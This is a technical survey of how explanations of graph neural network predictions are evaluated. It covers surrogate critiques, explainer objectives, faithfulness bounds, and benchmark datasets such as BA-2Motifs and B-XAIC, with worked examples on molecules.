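An explanation model that agrees with the original model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%. Rudin argues that users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust either model. But with a surrogate such as DnX's linear model, a user can compare the surrogate's prediction for an input with the original model's and reject the explanation if they differ.

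An error in a surrogate is harder to detect when its predictions match the model's. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the datasets Rudin has studied, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule about race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

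A surrogate can match a network's predictions on a whole dataset while using a different feature. Suppose the molecules in a dataset that have a nitro group are exactly those that have a carbon ring. A surrogate that uses only rings will then agree with a network that uses only nitro groups on every molecule in the dataset. Breaking the ring in one molecule and rerunning both models can reveal the difference, which comparing their predictions on the original dataset cannot do.

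### Omission and error

Rudin also objects that explanations can leave out too much. In one example, the saliency maps of a dog photograph looked essentially the same for the class "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps showed which pixels mattered to the network but not how it used them.

*ProtGNN* applies both objections to GNNs, stating that post-hoc explanations can be "inaccurate or incomplete". It cites Rudin for this and offers no separate proof. It also makes the stronger claims that such explanations "usually do not fit the original model precisely" and that post-hoc methods "fail to reveal the original reasoning process". Rudin's argument supports only the weaker claim that explanations can be inaccurate or incomplete. How often they are wrong is an empirical question, and a gradient is not fitted to the model at all.

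The argument also doesn't apply directly to a highlighted subgraph. A marked nitro group gives no predictions for other molecules, so it cannot disagree with the network in Rao's sense. If it came from a search for a small sufficient subgraph, it means that this fragment alone preserves the prediction. Running the network once on the fragment tests that claim. The claim may be true even though it omits almost everything else the network computed, and the explanation becomes false only if someone takes it to mean that nothing else mattered.

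### GSAT's argument about optimisation

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, argue that the problem lies in training the network before the explainer. Their own model, GSAT, learns to select a subgraph and to predict from it at the same time. They describe post-hoc explanation as two separate optimisations, where I is mutual information:

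```
stage 1:  find the weights θ that maximise  I( f_θ(G); Y )
stage 2:  keep θ fixed and find the explainer settings φ that maximise
          I( f_θ(G_S); Y ),  where G_S = g_φ(G) must satisfy a constraint
```

Here f is the network, Y is the label and g is the explainer, which selects the subgraph G_S. The constraint might be a limit on the number of edges. Miao and colleagues would prefer to solve a single problem:

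```
maximise  I( G_S; Y )  subject to  I( G_S; G ) ≤ γ
```

The limit γ restricts how much information the subgraph can carry about the whole graph. Miao and colleagues describe post-hoc explanation as a "one-step projection". Stage 1 finds a good model without this limit. Stage 2 moves from there to the point within the limit that loses the least information about the label. Since the network's weights can no longer adapt to the limit, another combination of network and explainer that satisfies it may be better.

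Theoretical arguments predict two failures. The first occurs because the network was trained on whole graphs, but the explainer gives it fragments. Suppose the network was trained only on molecules with at least ten atoms and gives an isolated nitro group a probability of 0.5 because the graph is so small. The explainer's objective then gives little reward for selecting the nitro group, even if the group determines the label, and the explainer may add irrelevant atoms until the fragment looks more like a molecule.

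The second failure is overfitting. An explainer that optimises too aggressively can select details that distinguish the labels of the training graphs only by chance.

Miao and colleagues tested these predictions with 10 random seeds, also varying the seed of the network being explained. They used BA-2Motif, an artificial dataset in which one of two small patterns determines the label, and a mutagenicity dataset. The networks reached about 100% accuracy on BA-2Motif and about 90% on the mutagenicity dataset. Miao and colleagues scored each explanation by how well it ranked edges in the expected subgraph above the others.

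On BA-2Motif, GNNExplainer's loss stayed high and its explanations were poor, as the first prediction implies. On the mutagenicity data, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations during the first 5 to 10 passes through the training set, while their losses were still high. Further training lowered the losses but made the explanations much worse. A user who doesn't already know the right explanation would have no reliable way to decide when to stop training.

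### Explaining the label or explaining the model

The main objection to this argument is that GSAT is designed to find the subgraph that determines the label, which may not be the one the network uses. Miao and colleagues would count an explainer as failing if it correctly showed that a network relies on an atom that is merely common among mutagenic molecules.

The formulas contain the same ambiguity. Stage 2 refers to the true label, whereas GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are meant to preserve the network's prediction. If the network is 90% accurate, its prediction differs from the true label for one graph in ten.

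The decline after 10 passes therefore has two possible explanations. PGExplainer and GraphMask may have overfitted, as Miao and colleagues believe, or they may have moved from the expected chemical groups towards other features that the network used. The reported losses are from training, so they cannot show which explanation is right. A loss that fell on training graphs but rose on new ones would suggest overfitting. If it fell on both, the explainers would have found something that affects the network more generally, although this could still be an artefact of giving the network fragments or fractional edges.

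The variation between seeds is also ambiguous, because two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different features, and a faithful explainer should then give different explanations. Miao and colleagues treat this sensitivity to the trained network as a weakness, but measuring the explainer's own instability would require rerunning it on the same network.

The objection is a weaker answer to the first predicted failure. A network's response to an isolated nitro group is a fact about the network, but it may not show how the network used that group inside a whole molecule.

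### Local explainers and several triggers

Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, prove two results about fitted explainers. The first concerns the graph information bottleneck, an objective that researchers often use to describe these methods:

```
minimise  I( G; G_S ) + α × H( Y | G_S )
```

The first term penalises information about the graph, and the second penalises uncertainty about the label. Huang, Shirani and Luo prove that if the graph determines the label, some optimal "explanation" depends on the graph only through that label.

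Suppose half of all molecules are mutagenic, each because of a nitro group in one of eight equally likely positions. Marking the group in its actual position conveys 2.5 bits on average, one for the class and, for the mutagenic half, three more for the position. Showing one fixed pattern for every mutagenic molecule and nothing for the rest conveys only 1 bit, yet identifies the label equally well. The fixed pattern therefore scores better on the objective, although it only repeats the prediction. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer avoid this problem because they compute their losses by running the selected subgraph through the trained network.

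The second result applies to local explainers, which decide whether to include a node using only the part of the graph within a fixed number of steps of it. PGExplainer is local because it scores each edge from the final vectors of its endpoints. Huang, Shirani and Luo consider tasks where any one of several distant patterns makes the label positive, against a background of random edges. They prove that no local explainer is optimal under a modified objective that includes the network's output, if α is large enough.

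To illustrate what "optimal" means here, suppose two patterns each occur independently in half of the graphs. A local explainer cannot check whether the second pattern is present elsewhere before deciding to omit the first, so it must keep both wherever they occur to preserve every prediction. Its explanations carry 2 bits of information. An explainer that looks at the whole graph can omit the second pattern whenever the first is present, which reduces the information to 1.5 bits.

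The objective ranks the shorter explanation higher, but the longer one is more complete if the network responds to both patterns. The theorem therefore proves that PGExplainer can miss the most concise explanation, but it doesn't prove that PGExplainer misdescribes the network.

Huang, Shirani and Luo also propose a remedy, K-FactExplainer, which combines k small explainers using weights that depend on the whole graph. On MUTAG, it scored 0.915 for ranking the expected edges above others, compared with PGExplainer's 0.843. In theory, two explainers should be enough for nitro and amino groups, but k = 2 scored only 0.801, and the improvement appeared at k = 3.

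Some of the benefit may come from making up for information lost from the GNN's node vectors. On the artificial dataset Tree-Circles, widening these vectors from 20 numbers to 80 raised the score with k = 1 from 0.758 to 0.871, and adding explainers then made no difference. All these scores measure agreement with the expected patterns, so they are evidence of plausibility.

### Upper bounds on unfaithfulness and instability

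Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, define unfaithfulness without using an expected explanation. They take a node u and a set 𝒦 of slightly altered copies, apply the same explanation E to each, and average the change in the network's output:

```
unfaithfulness = (1/|𝒦|) × sum over u′ in 𝒦 of ‖ f(G_u′) − f(G_u′ masked by E) ‖
              ≤ γ × ( (1 + |𝒦|) / |𝒦| ) × ‖Δ‖
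```

Δ is the change in the node's vector when the mask removes everything the explanation leaves out. The factor γ limits how much the network's weights and activation functions can amplify that change.

This is an upper bound, so it can show that an explanation is nearly faithful but not that it is unfaithful. With γ = 2, ten nodes in 𝒦 and ‖Δ‖ = 0.05, unfaithfulness is at most 0.11. With ‖Δ‖ = 1, the bound is 2.2, which gives no information because two sets of class probabilities are at most about 1.41 apart.

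Agarwal and colleagues also derive bounds on instability, the change in an explanation after a small change to the input. For GraphMask, the change in each gate is at most a constant times the change in the node vectors it reads. For plain gradients, the bound is:

```
‖ gradient at x′ − gradient at x ‖ ≤ constant × ‖ x′ − x ‖
```

Agarwal and colleagues state this bound for any activation function whose output changes at a limited rate, which includes ReLU, but it cannot hold where a ReLU switches on. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of ReLU(x − 10), whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 10. Two inputs on opposite sides of 10 can be arbitrarily close together and still have gradients that differ by 1.

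Random sets of edges had the best (lowest) unfaithfulness score on most of the nine datasets tested. On a graph of credit card customers, random edges scored 0.020, compared with 0.021 for GNNExplainer and 0.028 for PGExplainer. GraphMask did better, at 0.012. Most of the explainers may have found nothing useful, or the test may be weak. Masking edges leaves the node's own features intact, so almost any edge mask will score well if the network relies mainly on those features. Random feature masks scored much worse on the same data, at 0.098.

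### When perfect faithfulness is uninformative

The results so far concern particular explainers or objectives. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) proves a limit that applies to any explanatory subgraph if the GNN is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs.

They call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. A strictly faithful explanation meets both conditions. For an injective GNN with L layers, when the allowed changes only remove things, they prove:

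```
node classification:   strictly faithful explanation = everything within L steps of the node
graph classification:  strictly faithful explanation = the whole graph
```

In an injective graph neural network, changing any part of the graph that can reach the output alters the output at least slightly, so an explanation that leaves out such a part is not strictly sufficient. The only strictly faithful explanation therefore includes everything that can reach the output. This explanation is the same for every injective network with the same number of layers, whatever the weights, so it gives no information about what a particular network learned.

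In the proof, even a change in probability from 0.9000 to 0.8999 counts as a failure of sufficiency. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that a user can get a smaller, more informative explanation by accepting one that is faithful enough. The user then has to choose a tolerance, which the network does not determine. Many GNNs are also not injective, including those that average messages and so cannot count identical neighbours. The theorem does not extend to modular GNNs, which select a subgraph and predict from it.

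Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation can score perfectly under one way of altering the graph and very badly under another. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which changes the test allowed.

One flaw of Fid+ is that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation need not lower its score. Suppose a one-layer GNN classifies the first node in a long chain. Only the edge to the second node can affect the prediction, so removing that edge has the same effect as removing the whole chain. Fid+ therefore gives the same score to an explanation containing only that edge and one containing the whole chain.

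Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead, so that irrelevant edges dilute the effect. On one dataset, expanding the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% lowered their necessity score from 54 to 34, while the score for a version of Fid+ that deletes edges at random rose from 18 to 21.

### Two groups, each enough alone

Let a and b be 1 if a molecule contains a first and a second nitro group, and suppose a network computes:

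```
f = min(1, a + b)
```

In the earlier molecule with two nitro groups, either group alone is enough for the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues use an equivalent network to show that gradients and removing one input at a time can both miss inputs that matter.

At a = b = 1, a tiny change to either input has no effect, so both gradients are 0. Removing one group also changes nothing. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) follows the path where a = b = t and the output is min(1, 2t). Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each group scores 1/2. The Shapley values are also 1/2, because whichever group joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing.

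A GNNExplainer-style mask depends on its starting values. If it starts at 0.6 for a and 0.5 for b, the size penalty lowers both values until they add up to about 1. The entropy penalty then pushes the larger value towards 1 and the smaller towards 0, leaving only a. If the starting values are reversed, the mask keeps only b.

| Method | a | b | What is true | What would be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
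| Gradient | 0 | 0 | A tiny change to either has no effect | Neither group matters |
| Single removal | 0 | 0 | The output survives the loss of either group | It survives the loss of both |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Each gets half of the rise along the chosen path | Removing one would lower the output by 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | Each adds 1/2 on average over the two orders | Each adds 1/2 in every order |
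| Smallest mask | 1 | 0, or the reverse | The marked group is enough alone | The network ignores the other group |

None of these results is false as an answer to the question its method poses, but all of them are incomplete. Even the equal scores from integrated gradients and Shapley values fail to show that either group is enough, because two quite different networks produce the same scores:

| Network | Both groups | One group | Neither | Integrated gradients and Shapley |
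|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The first network outputs 1 if either group is present, the second adds 1/2 for each group present, and the third outputs 1 only if both are present. Removing one group at a time from the full input lowers the output by 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively, which distinguishes the three networks from each other. It does not distinguish the first network from one that ignores both groups and always outputs 1.

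### Fitted explainers and computed scores

Rudin's argument applies most directly to surrogates, since their predictions can differ from the network's. Learned masks don't approximate the whole network, but they depend on an optimisation that can stop early, exploit fractional edges or settle on one of several equally good answers. If a mask leaves out a group, the mask alone doesn't show whether the network didn't use that group or the optimisation found a good mask without it.

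Gradients and decomposition scores involve no such fit. For a given network and input, the gradient has a definite value that software can calculate almost exactly. Integrated gradients also has a definite value once the user chooses a baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that it is the only method within a broad class that satisfies certain conditions. One set includes completeness, a zero score for any input the function does not depend on, and a requirement that the scores for a sum of two functions equal the sum of their separate scores.

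These guarantees concern how a method divides up the output, and another method may divide it differently. DeepLIFT, a decomposition method from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's value with its value on a reference input. For a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, DeepLIFT's basic rule assigns all the credit to the smaller one, even though both affect the result. The rule's arithmetic is correct, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know which inputs the network compares.

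SubgraphX and ZORRO fall between fitted explainers and computed scores. They score subgraphs by running the network itself, without training anything, but their searches may miss a better subgraph.

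## Tests on tasks where the right explanation is known

To find out how often explainers go wrong in practice, researchers build tasks where the right explanation is known. They plant a pattern that determines the label, train a GNN until it predicts the label well, and check whether the explainer scores the pattern highest. They call this pattern the ground-truth explanation. The test is fair only if the GNN uses that pattern to predict the label, and most of the debate is about how to ensure this.

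### BA-Shapes and BA-2Motifs

Ying and colleagues introduced BA-Shapes together with GNNExplainer. The dataset is a single graph with a random base of 300 nodes, 80 attached "houses" and some random extra edges as noise. Each house is a triangle on top of a square, with five nodes and six edges. The network classifies every node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as part of the base. For a node in a house, the expected explanation is the whole house.

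BA-2Motifs, which Luo and colleagues introduced with PGExplainer, contains 1,000 graphs, each with a random base and either a house or a ring of five nodes attached. The network classifies whole graphs by which of the two shapes is attached.

Papers often report results on these datasets as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from elsewhere. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, warn that the AUROC makes explainers look better than they are when the pattern is small. Suppose 6 of 600 edges belong to the house and the explainer ranks 12 irrelevant edges above all six. The AUROC is still 0.98, although a user who looked at the top 12 edges would see only irrelevant ones. For shoulder nodes in BA-Shapes,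 GNNExplainer had an AUROC of 0.98 but scored only 0.51 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are correct.

The usual cutoff of six edges is also unrealistic, because it assumes that the size of the house is already known. With that cutoff, GNNExplainer recovered 51% of the house for shoulder nodes, compared with 82% when it kept 20 edges. For top nodes, the network assigned 66% of the six-edge explanations a different class from the one they were meant to explain.

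### Chemical rules in real molecules

In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested attribution methods on real molecules. Their networks had to predict whether a molecule met a rule, such as containing a benzene ring, or containing both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. A program can check such a rule and list the atoms that satisfy it. For rules with two groups, the data contained equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second and neither, so a network could not succeed by looking for just one.

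Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 configurations for each combination of network type, task and method, and kept the best tenth, all of which scored above 95% on the task. CAM and integrated gradients ranked the expected atoms highest overall. The attribution scores declined late in training, even in networks that did not overfit. Since these methods don't train an explainer, the decline must come from a change in the networks.

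In another experiment, the label depended only on one group, P, but in the training data P appeared more and more often together with a second group, Q. As the overlap grew, the networks came to detect the combination of P and Q instead of P alone. A faithful explanation of such a network should mark Q too, although Q does not affect the label. CAM and integrated gradients tracked this change consistently for two of the network types. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a match with a fixed pattern, because the expected explanation changes with the network.

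### Other routes to the label

In 2021, Faber and colleagues challenged the practice of comparing explanations with a planted pattern. Their main objection is that the network may have learned another route to the label, in which case a mismatch need not be the explainer's fault. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, describe three of the problems that Faber and colleagues identified:

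- **Redundant evidence.** Several patterns may each be enough to determine the label, and the network may use any of them.
- **Weak networks.** A network that predicts poorly may rely on something unrelated to the pattern. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explainers, lists accuracies of only 0.48 to 0.79 for the networks in ZORRO's synthetic tests.
- **Trivial explanations.** A method that knows nothing about the network may still find the pattern. The ranking by graph structure alone that Pereira and colleagues tried, which beat every explainer they had tested on a GCN, is an example.

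BA-2Motifs turns out to have a second route. A house has six edges and a five-node ring has five, so a graph with a house has one edge more. With 25 nodes per graph, the average number of neighbours per node is:

```
with a ring:   2 × 25 / 25 = 2.00
with a house:  2 × 26 / 25 = 2.08
```

A network can therefore classify every graph correctly from its average number of neighbours, without recognising a house. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found signs that one type of network does this. They trained three types, all of which reached 100% accuracy, and compared their explanations with two candidate answers, the planted pattern and the set of nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average. The table gives the AUROC for two of the networks, a GIN and a graph echo state network (GESN), which leaves its message-passing weights untrained.

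| Network and explainer | Match with the planted pattern | Match with high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GIN, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GIN, CAM | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GESN, integrated gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GESN, CAM | 0.77 | 1.00 |

If integrated gradients were judged only by the planted pattern, it would look perfect on the GIN and mediocre on the GESN, even though it may have described both correctly. However, Fontanesi and colleagues used the explanations themselves to infer what each network had learned, which is circular if the explainers are in doubt. They also note that gradient-based scores favour high-degree nodes when all nodes have the same features, as in this test. A more direct test would be to run the networks on graphs where the two rules disagree, such as one with a ring and an extra edge in the base.

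In BA-Shapes, a network can classify a node correctly from only part of the house. Himmelhuber and colleagues gave a three-layer GCN various fragments around a left shoulder node. The whole house led to the correct class in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone, with similarly low uncertainty. A benchmark that expects the whole house would penalize an explainer for returning only the square, although the square is a smaller sufficient explanation. They propose testing several fragments on the trained network and using the best one as the ground truth. This bases the ground truth on the network's behavior, but it only tests whether a fragment is sufficient. A network may classify the node correctly from the square alone and still use the roof when it is present.

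### Tasks with fewer routes

Faber and colleagues designed three tasks to avoid these problems. In the infection task, similar to an earlier one by Baldassarre and Azizpour, the network predicts each node's distance from the nearest infected node. The expected explanation is the path between the two nodes. If there is only one shortest path, nothing else in the graph reveals the distance. The path is still an incomplete explanation, because the label also depends on no other infected node being closer, and marked edges cannot show that.

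The community task uses a graph made of densely linked groups. The network predicts the colour of each node's group, so the evidence should come from other members of the same group.

The third task tests how explainers handle negative evidence. A node's label depends on whether it has more red or more blue neighbours, and white neighbours don't matter. If the network predicts "red", an explainer should distinguish the blue neighbours, which count against the prediction, from the white ones.

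GNNExplainer fails to make this distinction. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, show why. Suppose each red neighbour adds 1 to the score for "red", each blue one subtracts 1, and a node has three red neighbours, one blue and one white. With a mask value m for each edge, the score is:

```
score = m1 + m2 + m3 − m4 + 0 × m5
```

To preserve the prediction, GNNExplainer raises the first three values to 1 and lowers m4 to 0. The white neighbour's m5 has no effect on the score, so the size penalty lowers it to 0 too. The blue and white neighbours end up with the same value, although the network uses one and ignores the other. He et al. prove more generally that if increasing an edge's weight from 0 to 1 always raises the score, the best mask value is 1, and if it always lowers the score, the best value is 0. A user can find the negative evidence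 by asking GNNExplainer to explain "blue" instead.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues built ShapeGGen, which generates many kinds of artificial graph with known explanations, as part of GraphXAI, a software library for testing explainers. They designed it to avoid redundant evidence, trivial explanations and weak networks, and used it to compare eight explainers. Their accuracy score is the number of elements in both the explanation and the expected pattern, divided by the number in at least one of them. SubgraphX's explanations were on average 146% more accurate than those of the other methods.

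That percentage is hard to interpret without the absolute scores, which also depend on the cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of nodes or edges. If a neighbourhood has 40 nodes and the pattern has five, the explanation contains ten nodes, so even a perfect ranking scores only 5/10. When several answers are valid, they count only the best match. This is fair if the network uses just one pattern. But if a molecule has two nitro groups and the network uses both, an explanation that highlights only one still gets full marks.

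On average, the eight explainers were less faithful when the pattern was larger. Agarwal and colleagues measured unfaithfulness from 0 to 1, based on how much the output changed when the network received only the features the explanation had selected. The average was 0.75 for a house-shaped pattern and about 60% lower for a triangle. For explanations of node features, the best method, plain gradients, beat random selection by only 0.001.

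Controlling the data makes other ways of predicting the label less likely, but it doesn't show which way a trained network uses. *BAGEL* also notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the ground truth. To find out, researchers have to test the network as well as the explainer.

### B-XAIC: seven rules on 50,000 molecules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, used seven rules to label 50,000 real molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. For each rule, they also recorded which atoms and bonds satisfy it. One rule concerns indoles, in which a benzene ring is fused to a five-membered ring that contains nitrogen. Another concerns PAINS, compounds that tend to cause false positives in laboratory screening. Chemists recognise PAINS by a list of 480 structural patterns.

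The main results are for a GIN. The table gives its F1 score (which combines precision and recall), averaged over both classes in proportion to their size. The last column comes from a separate check in which Proszewska and colleagues changed the atoms that satisfy the rule to carbon but kept the original labels.

| Rule | Molecules that satisfy it | GIN's F1 | F1 before and after the carbon substitution |
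|---|---|---|---|
| Contains boron | 2.2% | 99.96 | 99.80 → 0.00 |
| Contains phosphorus | 13.2% | 99.98 | 99.91 → 0.86 |
| Contains a halogen | 55.9% | 99.94 | 99.97 → 0.18 |
| Contains an indole | 36.8% | 98.32 | 99.33 → 8.55 |
| Matches a PAINS pattern | 32.9% | 92.90 | 94.02 → 39.63 |
| Has more than four rings | 30.1% | 99.62 | Not tested |
| Has a ring of more than six atoms | 5.7% | 92.98 | Not tested |

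The substitution gives strong evidence that the network uses the boron, phosphorus and halogen atoms. The GIN also scored at least 99% at recognising these atoms in molecules assembled from random atoms, so it is unlikely to rely on other features of real compounds.

The evidence is weaker for the more complex rules. An indole has eight carbons and one nitrogen, not counting hydrogens, so the substitution changes only the nitrogen. The drop in F1 shows that the network depends on that nitrogen, but not that it uses all nine atoms. On PAINS, F1 is still nearly 40 after the substitution.

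The high F1 for large rings is misleading because only 5.7% of molecules have one, and a network that always predicted "no" would score about 91.6. The GIN's F1 is 70.01 when both classes are weighted equally. Combined with the high F1, this implies an F1 of about 44 on the molecules that do have a large ring. If an explainer fails to mark the ring in one of these molecules, the network may not have detected it either.

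### Marking nothing when nothing is there

If a molecule contains no boron, no atom in it is responsible for the answer "no boron". Earlier tests mostly ignored such cases, partly because an AUROC is undefined when the expected explanation is empty. Proszewska and colleagues therefore give each explainer two scores. If the pattern is present, they use the AUROC. If it is absent, they check whether any atom's score is an outlier, using the middle half of the scores as a reference:

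```
lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)
upper limit = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)
```

A quarter of the scores fall below Q1, and three quarters fall below Q3. If Q1 is 0.2 and Q3 is 0.4, the limits are −0.1 and 0.7, and an atom with a score of 0.9 is an outlier. A molecule counts as 1 if it has no outliers and 0 otherwise. The rule doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it works equally well for explainers whose scores lie near zero and those whose scores lie near 4.5.

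These are the results for atoms, averaged over the seven tasks:

| Family | Explainer | Pattern present (AUROC) | Pattern absent (share without outliers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Saliency | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gradient | Input × gradient | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Gradient | Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Gradient | Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
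| Graph-specific | GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Graph-specific | GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Graph-specific | PGM-Explainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Graph-specific | FlowX | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Graph-specific | SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Graph-specific | GraphSHAP-IQ | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Perturbation | Shapley value sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Surrogate | DnX | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Surrogate | FastDnX | 0.69 | 0.12 |

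Gradient methods were the best at locating a pattern, with scores of 0.81 to 0.87. But all of them except deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, singled out at least one atom in roughly half or more of the molecules without the pattern. PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX rarely did so, although they were less accurate when the pattern was present. GNNExplainer was mediocre on both measures. The surrogates did worst on molecules without the pattern, and FastDnX singled out atoms in 88% of them. Proszewska and colleagues had expected this, because a linear model cannot easily express that a pattern is absent.

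An explainer that gave every atom the same score would get 0.5 when the pattern is present and 1 when it is absent. Its average of 0.75 would beat 11 of the 14 explainers, so the two scores are more informative separately.

An explainer can also pass the outlier test by marking more atoms. Suppose it gives 1 to some atoms in a 30-atom molecule and 0 to the rest. If it marks six atoms, Q1 and Q3 are both 0, so all six are outliers and the explainer fails. If it marks nine, Q3 rises to 1 and the upper limit to 2.5, so no atom is an outlier and the explainer passes. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the explainer left the molecule unmarked, and Proszewska and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

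An explanation can also fail the test while describing the network accurately. Proszewska and colleagues point out that a network's output can be more sensitive to some atoms than others even when none is relevant to the rule. Higher saliency scores for those atoms would then be correct, but many users would mistake the highlighted atoms for the reason for the answer.

For bonds, the trade-off was more extreme. PGExplainer was best at locating patterns, with an AUROC of 0.72, but it marked outlying bonds in 98% of molecules without a pattern. GNNExplainer and FlowX did best on pattern-free molecules, but their AUROCs for locating patterns were only 0.56 and 0.54. Deconvolution marked no outlying atoms in most pattern-free molecules but marked outlying bonds in most of the same molecules.

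### Separating the network's errors from the explainer's

When the comparison was limited to molecules that the GIN classified correctly, the scores for atoms on the two hardest rules, PAINS and large rings, changed by at most 0.06, except that deconvolution's AUROC on PAINS rose from 0.44 to 0.70. Wrong predictions therefore account for little of the explainers' poor performance, but a network can also classify a molecule correctly for a reason other than the rule.

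A further experiment addresses this possibility. For 22 to 100 small molecules per task, Proszewska and colleagues calculated the exact Shapley values of the trained GIN by deleting every possible combination of atoms. This leaves no sampling error and no optimisation that could go wrong. They then checked whether the atoms with the highest values were the ones in the rule:

| Rule | Average AUROC | Lowest for any molecule |
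|---|---|---|
| Boron | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phosphorus | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halogen | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Indole | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| PAINS | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Large ring | 0.76 | 0.54 |

On the first four rules, the right atoms can be identified almost perfectly from the network's behaviour, so if an explainer misses them, the fault is in the explainer. On PAINS and large rings, even an exact calculation often disagrees with the rule. The best approximate explainers scored 0.79 and 0.77 on these two tasks, about the same as the exact calculation, though on a different set of molecules. Much of the shortfall on these tasks may therefore come from the network, or from its response to molecules with atoms missing, rather than from errors in the explainers.

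Results from other architectures support this. On the ring-counting task, networks with a higher F1 also had much better explanations of atoms, and the correlation between the two was 0.93. On the three single-atom tasks, which nearly all the networks solved, the correlations were close to zero.

### From known rules to unknown ones

Proszewska and colleagues compare B-XAIC to a unit test, which programmers run on a small piece of code before trusting the whole program. The rule is simple and the network demonstrably uses it, so if an explainer highlights an arbitrary carbon when a molecule contains boron, there is little reason to trust it on a harder problem. Passing the test is less informative, because an explainer can find a single boron atom without handling the interactions between chemical groups that can determine whether a drug is toxic.

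Real datasets usually have no known rule to compare explanations with. Even in MUTAG, where chemists expect nitro groups to matter, the labels come from experiments and may depend on subtler factors. Results on artificial tasks are also a poor guide for choosing an explainer, since *GraphFramEx* found that rankings from the early synthetic datasets did not carry over to real data.

Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, try to narrow this gap by searching real datasets for groups of molecules in which the presence of one substructure separates the classes. Their program finds these substructures by repeatedly relabelling each atom according to its neighbours' labels, which can distinguish at least as many graphs as ordinary message passing. The first release, OpenGraphXAI, contains 15 tasks from 11 molecular datasets,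 and the code can generate more than 2,000 others. The method ensures that a GNN can learn the chosen substructure. But another property of the selected molecules, such as their size, might also separate the classes, as the number of edges does in BA-2Motifs, so each new task needs a check of what the network learned.

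## Tests that change the graph and rerun the model

When no rule is known, researchers usually score explanations by deleting parts of the graph. The most common scores are Fid+, which removes the explanatory subgraph, and Fid−, which keeps only that subgraph. Both work on any dataset and measure the network's behaviour instead of agreement with an expected pattern. They remain in common use. For example, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), which proposes a new explainer, reports both and warns that altering the graphs may distort the scores.

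### Graphs with pieces missing

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, trace the distortion to fragments that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training graphs. For example, an isolated nitro group from MUTAG has only two edges. If the network's probability for "mutagenic" falls from 0.90 on the molecule to 0.50 on the fragment, the drop worsens the explanation's Fid− score, even if the network relied on exactly that group.

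The same problem can make a bad explanation look good on Fid+. Suppose an explainer marks an irrelevant chain of carbons in the middle of a molecule. Removing the chain leaves two disconnected pieces, and because every training molecule was in one piece, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40, for a Fid+ of 0.50. The network does respond to the removal, but that doesn't show that it used the chain as evidence in the intact molecule.

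*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) tested how badly this can distort a ranking by scoring three artificial "explainers" alongside real ones. Truth marks the expected pattern, Inverse marks everything else, and Random gives every edge a random weight. The paper's faithfulness score is high when the explanation alone preserves the network's output, which is also when Fid− is low.

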